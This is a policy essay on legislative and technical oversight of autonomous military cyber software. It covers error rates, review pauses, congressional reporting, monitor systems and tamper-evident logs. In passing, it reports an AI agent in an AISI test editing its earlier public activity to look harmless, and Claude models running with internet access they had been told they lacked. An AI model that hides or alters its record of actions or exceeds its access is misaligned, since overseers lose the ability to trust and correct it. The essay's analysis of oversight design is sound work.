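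More accurate software can still make more mistakes if it is also faster. Tutelage, the Pentagon tool that inspected three million packets a second, would make about 520 mistakes in 48 hours even if it misjudged only one packet in a billion. A wrongly blocked packet usually does little harm, so the count doesn't measure damage. Deeks notes that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, worried that an automated counterattack might crash an airplane, which would matter more than all 520 packet mistakes.

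Now suppose the software must pause after every 100 actions until a person has checked them. The expected number of mistakes before the first check is 0.01, so the batch has about a 1 percent chance of containing one. At one action a second, the first check comes after 100 seconds.

The drop from 17 to 0.01 looks enormous because the two figures cover very different amounts of work. If reviewers approve every batch without looking closely, the software still makes one mistake in every 10,000 actions. Reviewers would also see about 99 clean batches for each one with a mistake, which would make them less likely to spot it. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, calls the underlying problem "automation bias", the tendency to overrate a machine's accuracy. The checks also take time, and if each one lasts ten minutes, the software works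 for 100 seconds in every 700, or one-seventh of the time.

All of this assumes that mistakes are independent, but software mistakes often share a cause. Suppose a bad rule makes the software misidentify a certain hospital system, which appears in only one batch out of 10,000, and the software gets all 100 actions in that batch wrong. The average is still one mistake in 10,000 actions, but all the mistakes are in the same batch.

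A pause is much more useful against this kind of fault. Without one, the software might attack hospital systems for as long as it kept encountering them, and could make up to 172,800 mistakes in 48 hours. A pause stops it at 100 mistakes, and a reviewer is far more likely to notice 100 identical mistakes than a single one.

Backup checks also help less when they fail for the same reasons. If two independent checks each miss one mistake in 100, together they will miss only one in 10,000. If they always miss the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing. The matching Patriot reports of a nonexistent missile may have been an example.

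### Why legislatures fall behind

The arithmetic holds only if somebody eventually learns of the fault and understands it. Deeks doubts that legislatures will manage this with autonomous cyber tools. Legislators may not know that a system exists, because the laws that fund weapons do not always describe them in detail. Those who do know may not understand it. Deeks points to a 2016 encryption bill by several US senators, which critics attacked partly because its sponsors seemed to misunderstand the technology. The NSA's trouble with its phone records is more worrying, because if staff within the agency misunderstood how their own system worked, legislators had little chance of understanding it.

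Once a government has released a tool that can reach outside its own networks and do serious damage, the tool acts too quickly for anyone to consult the legislature about a particular operation. Reconstructing events afterwards is also harder than in an ordinary war. Journalists have no battlefield to visit or troops to interview, and investigators must recreate an exchange between programs and then explain it to committee members who are not engineers.

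Deeks worries most that two states could escalate significantly within the 48 hours the Pentagon has to send its notice. Each side's software might respond to the other's in ways neither side planned, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. Operators would have trouble signalling restraint during an exchange they had not planned. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines, so an automatic reply could hit an uninvolved country. A third state could also deliberately set two rivals' systems against each other.

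Some scholars think the fear of escalation in cyberspace is overblown. They point out that escalation has rarely happened, perhaps because a state that wants to retaliate often has no suitable tool ready. Deeks replies that autonomous tools may weaken this constraint, because they could find and enter an opponent's systems with less manual preparation. Nobody has good evidence on whether highly autonomous systems make escalation more likely, because people planned and ran most of the operations on record.

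If Deeks is right about escalation, a shorter deadline would not help much, because Congress cannot debate and pass a law in 48 hours, let alone ten minutes. Most of her remedies therefore apply before anyone switches the software on, and she concedes that there is "ample room in advance" to shape an autonomous system and how the military uses it.

She proposes that legislatures decide where the military may use autonomous tools, against whom, and what effects they will tolerate. A law could require "hard stops on escalation", software whose decisions people can interpret, and effects that operators can reverse. Reversibility is the most promising of these for later review, because it reduces the harm each mistake does while the review takes place. But restoring a hospital's server does not help a patient who needed it while it was down.

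Deeks would also send the 48-hour reports on operations against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees. More of the people who should see the reports could then read them, including the Senate committee that lacked information about cyber operations against Iran in 2020. Deeks would also extend the reporting duty to sensitive operations against any state, but section 395 has covered most of that extension since 2021.

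To help members understand what they read, she suggests training for staff, committees devoted to cyber issues, and a commission of independent experts with security clearances. The commission looks the most useful because it could study a system for months and build knowledge that a busy member never will. It would need substantial staff and money. Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one possible model, would need a much larger remit and budget to do this job.

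Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, proposes a framework law for high-risk uses of AI, with reports modelled on those for covert action and notices modelled on the War Powers Resolution. In a review of the book, Patel objects that such notices presume separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system that supports commanders may run day and night. Congress would first have to decide which AI-assisted decisions or incidents should trigger a notice. The objection is strong. The 4,000 automatic responses in an hour under section 395 raise the same difficulty, and the 2026 war showed how much an executive can gain by choosing where one event ends and the next begins.

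In a March 2026 lecture, Deeks said that the United States and its allies "are going to need speed" against incoming attacks. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that she suggested a law requiring the President to approve high-risk uses of AI. She expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forced it to do more. Presidential approval would at least identify who was responsible, but one approval could cover a system that acts millions of times.

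### Reviewing the people behind the software

The best reply to Deeks is that review only has to keep pace with the people who write the software's limits, choose its targets and release each new version. They do this over weeks or months, so even though the software acts every second, a yearly inspection is not slow compared with the committee that approves the next update.

Later review can influence machine-speed action through the software's designers, who, unlike the software, have careers to protect. An engineer who expects to explain a targeting rule to a hostile senator has a reason to test it properly. Zegart, in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, describes what some intelligence officials call "the threat of the green felt table", meaning the prospect of a future congressional hearing. The threat can stop officials from trying something, and from outside this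 looks as if no oversight took place. Feinstein likewise argues that hearings after the event help politicians control agencies.

Reviewers also have advantages with software that they lack with people. They can read a log of what the software did, rerun it under altered conditions, as AISI did, and correct every copy with one update, whereas retraining thousands of FBI agents took years. A single correction can therefore remove faults with a common cause, which are the most dangerous kind.

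Later review works for mistakes that are small or reversible, since it can catch the pattern before the damage adds up, but it fails when a single action starts a war. It also needs a stable system to review. Deeks describes systems that keep learning after deployment, and a finding about what such a system did in March may not apply to the version running in June. Repairs can also introduce new faults, as when the NSA hurried to fix its alert list and loaded the wrong one. An update that reaches every copy at once can spread such a fault just as quickly as it spreads a correction.

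The Patriot upgrade's poor results in the 2006 tests are a reason not to expect too much from updates, because fixing a bad rule is sometimes harder than finding it.

### Who would complain?

Somebody has to start a review. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to find out what agencies are doing. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations on its own initiative by examining "a sample of executive agency activities" (quoted in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*). In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and complain. Fire-alarm oversight suits members of Congress because they can leave the monitoring to others and take credit for fixing problems that voters already care about.

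The method depends on someone noticing the problem and being free to speak. Grossman and Simon (2008) argue in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* that it works badly for secret agencies because few outsiders can see what they do. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that journalists and interest groups watch nearly everything else the government does, but "intelligence is a black box". Congress therefore relies heavily on leaks and whistleblowers. A leak to the *New York Times* exposed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in 2005.

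Few people are in a position to complain about a secret automated operation. The owner of a disabled server may notice the damage but not know who caused it, and a foreign owner has no representative in Congress. The target's government may know exactly what happened, but it is more likely to retaliate or keep quiet than to complain to a Senate committee. Allies and technology companies are better placed to object. Deeks notes that some companies can trace attacks with their own tools and have the expertise to criticise government operations. But many also sell to the government, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

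Automation leaves fewer insiders who could complain. An operation that once needed a room full of people might need two, and they might not see the individual actions. But having many insiders does not guarantee a complaint. The NSA staff who knew what was on the alert list apparently saw nothing to complain about.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement between scholars who assume that expert officials will mislead legislators and others who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. The NSA case fits neither view well, because nobody seems to have set out to mislead the court, yet regular oversight still failed.

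Secret automated operations set off few alarms, so they need more patrols, which Congress is reluctant to conduct. Zegart counted 23 hearings by the House Intelligence Committee in 2005, compared with 104 by the Foreign Affairs Committee. Only two of the 535 members of one recent Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Members gain few votes from work they cannot discuss. Former Senator Mike DeWine said of intelligence officials that "you have to ask the right questions", so even a diligent patrol can miss a great deal.

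Governments can create more potential complainants, as Japan does by requiring officers to tell a computer's administrator about an operation. Designers can also set software to alert an overseer whenever it touches something outside its approved list. AISI's agents might have stopped sooner if such a check had existed in July.

### Limits and automatic pauses

Limits built into the software are the only control that works as fast as the software does. A program can check whether a server is on a permitted list in far less than a second, so the defender loses almost no time. But the limits make the defender less flexible, and an attacker who learns that the software will not act against machines in neutral countries will operate from one of them.

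Some limits also slow action. One proposal that Deeks cites would let a cyber weapon find targets alone but require a person to confirm each attack. That delay is reasonable for a planned operation but could be ruinous for a defender under heavy attack. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, suggested separating AI cyber systems from one another. This would keep one system's fault from spreading, but it would also prevent the systems from sharing warnings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado similarly lacked a view of the wider air picture.

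Someone also has to test that a documented limit is actually enforced. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents in tests run by its outside partner to a configuration mistake that gave Claude models internet access they had been told they did not have.

An automatic suspension pending review stops the software before anyone has understood the problem, which a notice cannot do. If an outside overseer must agree before the software restarts, the review of one batch becomes prior approval for the next.

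Pausing for review leaves a gap in the defender's protection, like the one that opened when the Patriot batteries lost their authority to fire. An attacker could exploit the pause by sending 100 decoys and then the real attack. The defender would also need reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes about five people per seat. A fixed count is useless for very fast tools, because Tutelage would have reached 100 actions in about 33 millionths of a second.

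A narrower pause would avoid much of this. Deeks distinguishes software that fends off attacks within a government's own networks from software that reaches outside them. The pause could apply only to action outside those networks, so the software would keep blocking hostile traffic inside them while people checked whether it had been striking the right machines. Instead of a number, the trigger could also be an unexpected effect, such as a disabled server that was not on the target list. The pause would still give attackers a respite, but it would not leave the defender defenceless.

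### Live data, totals and logs

Live data would let an overseer follow an operation while it was running. This would suit the Dutch supervisor, which can order the services to stop. A congressional committee has no such power, so live data would mostly give it earlier notice. Any overseer would need software to pick out what matters, because one action a second makes 86,400 a day, too many for anyone to read individually.

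Margulies suggests having one or more systems monitor the main one. A second system that only watches doesn't delay the defender, but one that must approve each action slows every response. The second system should also differ enough from the first that it doesn't miss the same errors. Anthropic used Claude to check millions of Claude's own test records. This was practical at that scale, but it is a weak check on any error of judgement the models share.

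The larger drawback of live data is the security risk. A feed that shows which foreign systems a government is attacking would be valuable to any spy, and each additional screen would be another place to steal it. Overseers who watch an operation as it happens may also find it hard to criticise later, because they saw it and did not object.

Reporting totals and exceptions would solve the problem of 4,000 notices in an hour. The agency would report how many actions the software took, against which countries and with what results, and then describe each action that went wrong. This places no burden on a defender during an attack. But the exceptions are hard to find. If one action in 10,000 is faulty and the faults are independent, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one faulty action. An inspector would need to review about 30,000 actions to have a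 95 percent chance of finding one.

Random checks are better at finding common faults than rare ones. To catch rare faults, agencies should report actions that operators reversed, complaints from owners, effects outside the target list, and cases the software could not classify. The overseer should also choose some of the samples, because an agency that defines its own exceptions can define them narrowly. Someone needs to check the totals against the underlying records, as inspectors did with the FBI's incomplete counts.

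All of these checks depend on records that nobody has altered. A *tamper-evident log* makes changes visible. For each entry, the software calculates a short code from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone edits an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. The agency regularly deposits the latest code with an overseer, for example every hour, so that the overseer can detect whether the agency has changed an earlier entry and recalculated the codes that follow.

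Such a log proves only that nobody changed an entry after the deposit. The entry may have been false when the software wrote it, and an action that bypassed the log does not appear in it. During AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. A separate program should therefore record both the agent's actions and its stated reasons in a log the agent cannot change.

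The calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second, and storage is cheap at moderate speeds. If each entry is two kilobytes, one action a second fills about 170 megabytes a day. Three million packets a second would fill more than 500 terabytes a day, so a very fast defence would have to log its decisions to block traffic and only a sample of the rest. The main risk is theft, because an enemy who stole the full log could learn which systems the defender had entered. Nobody can learn anything from the codes alone, so the agency can deposit the codes with an overseer every hour and keep the entries in its own vault until an inspector comes to read them.
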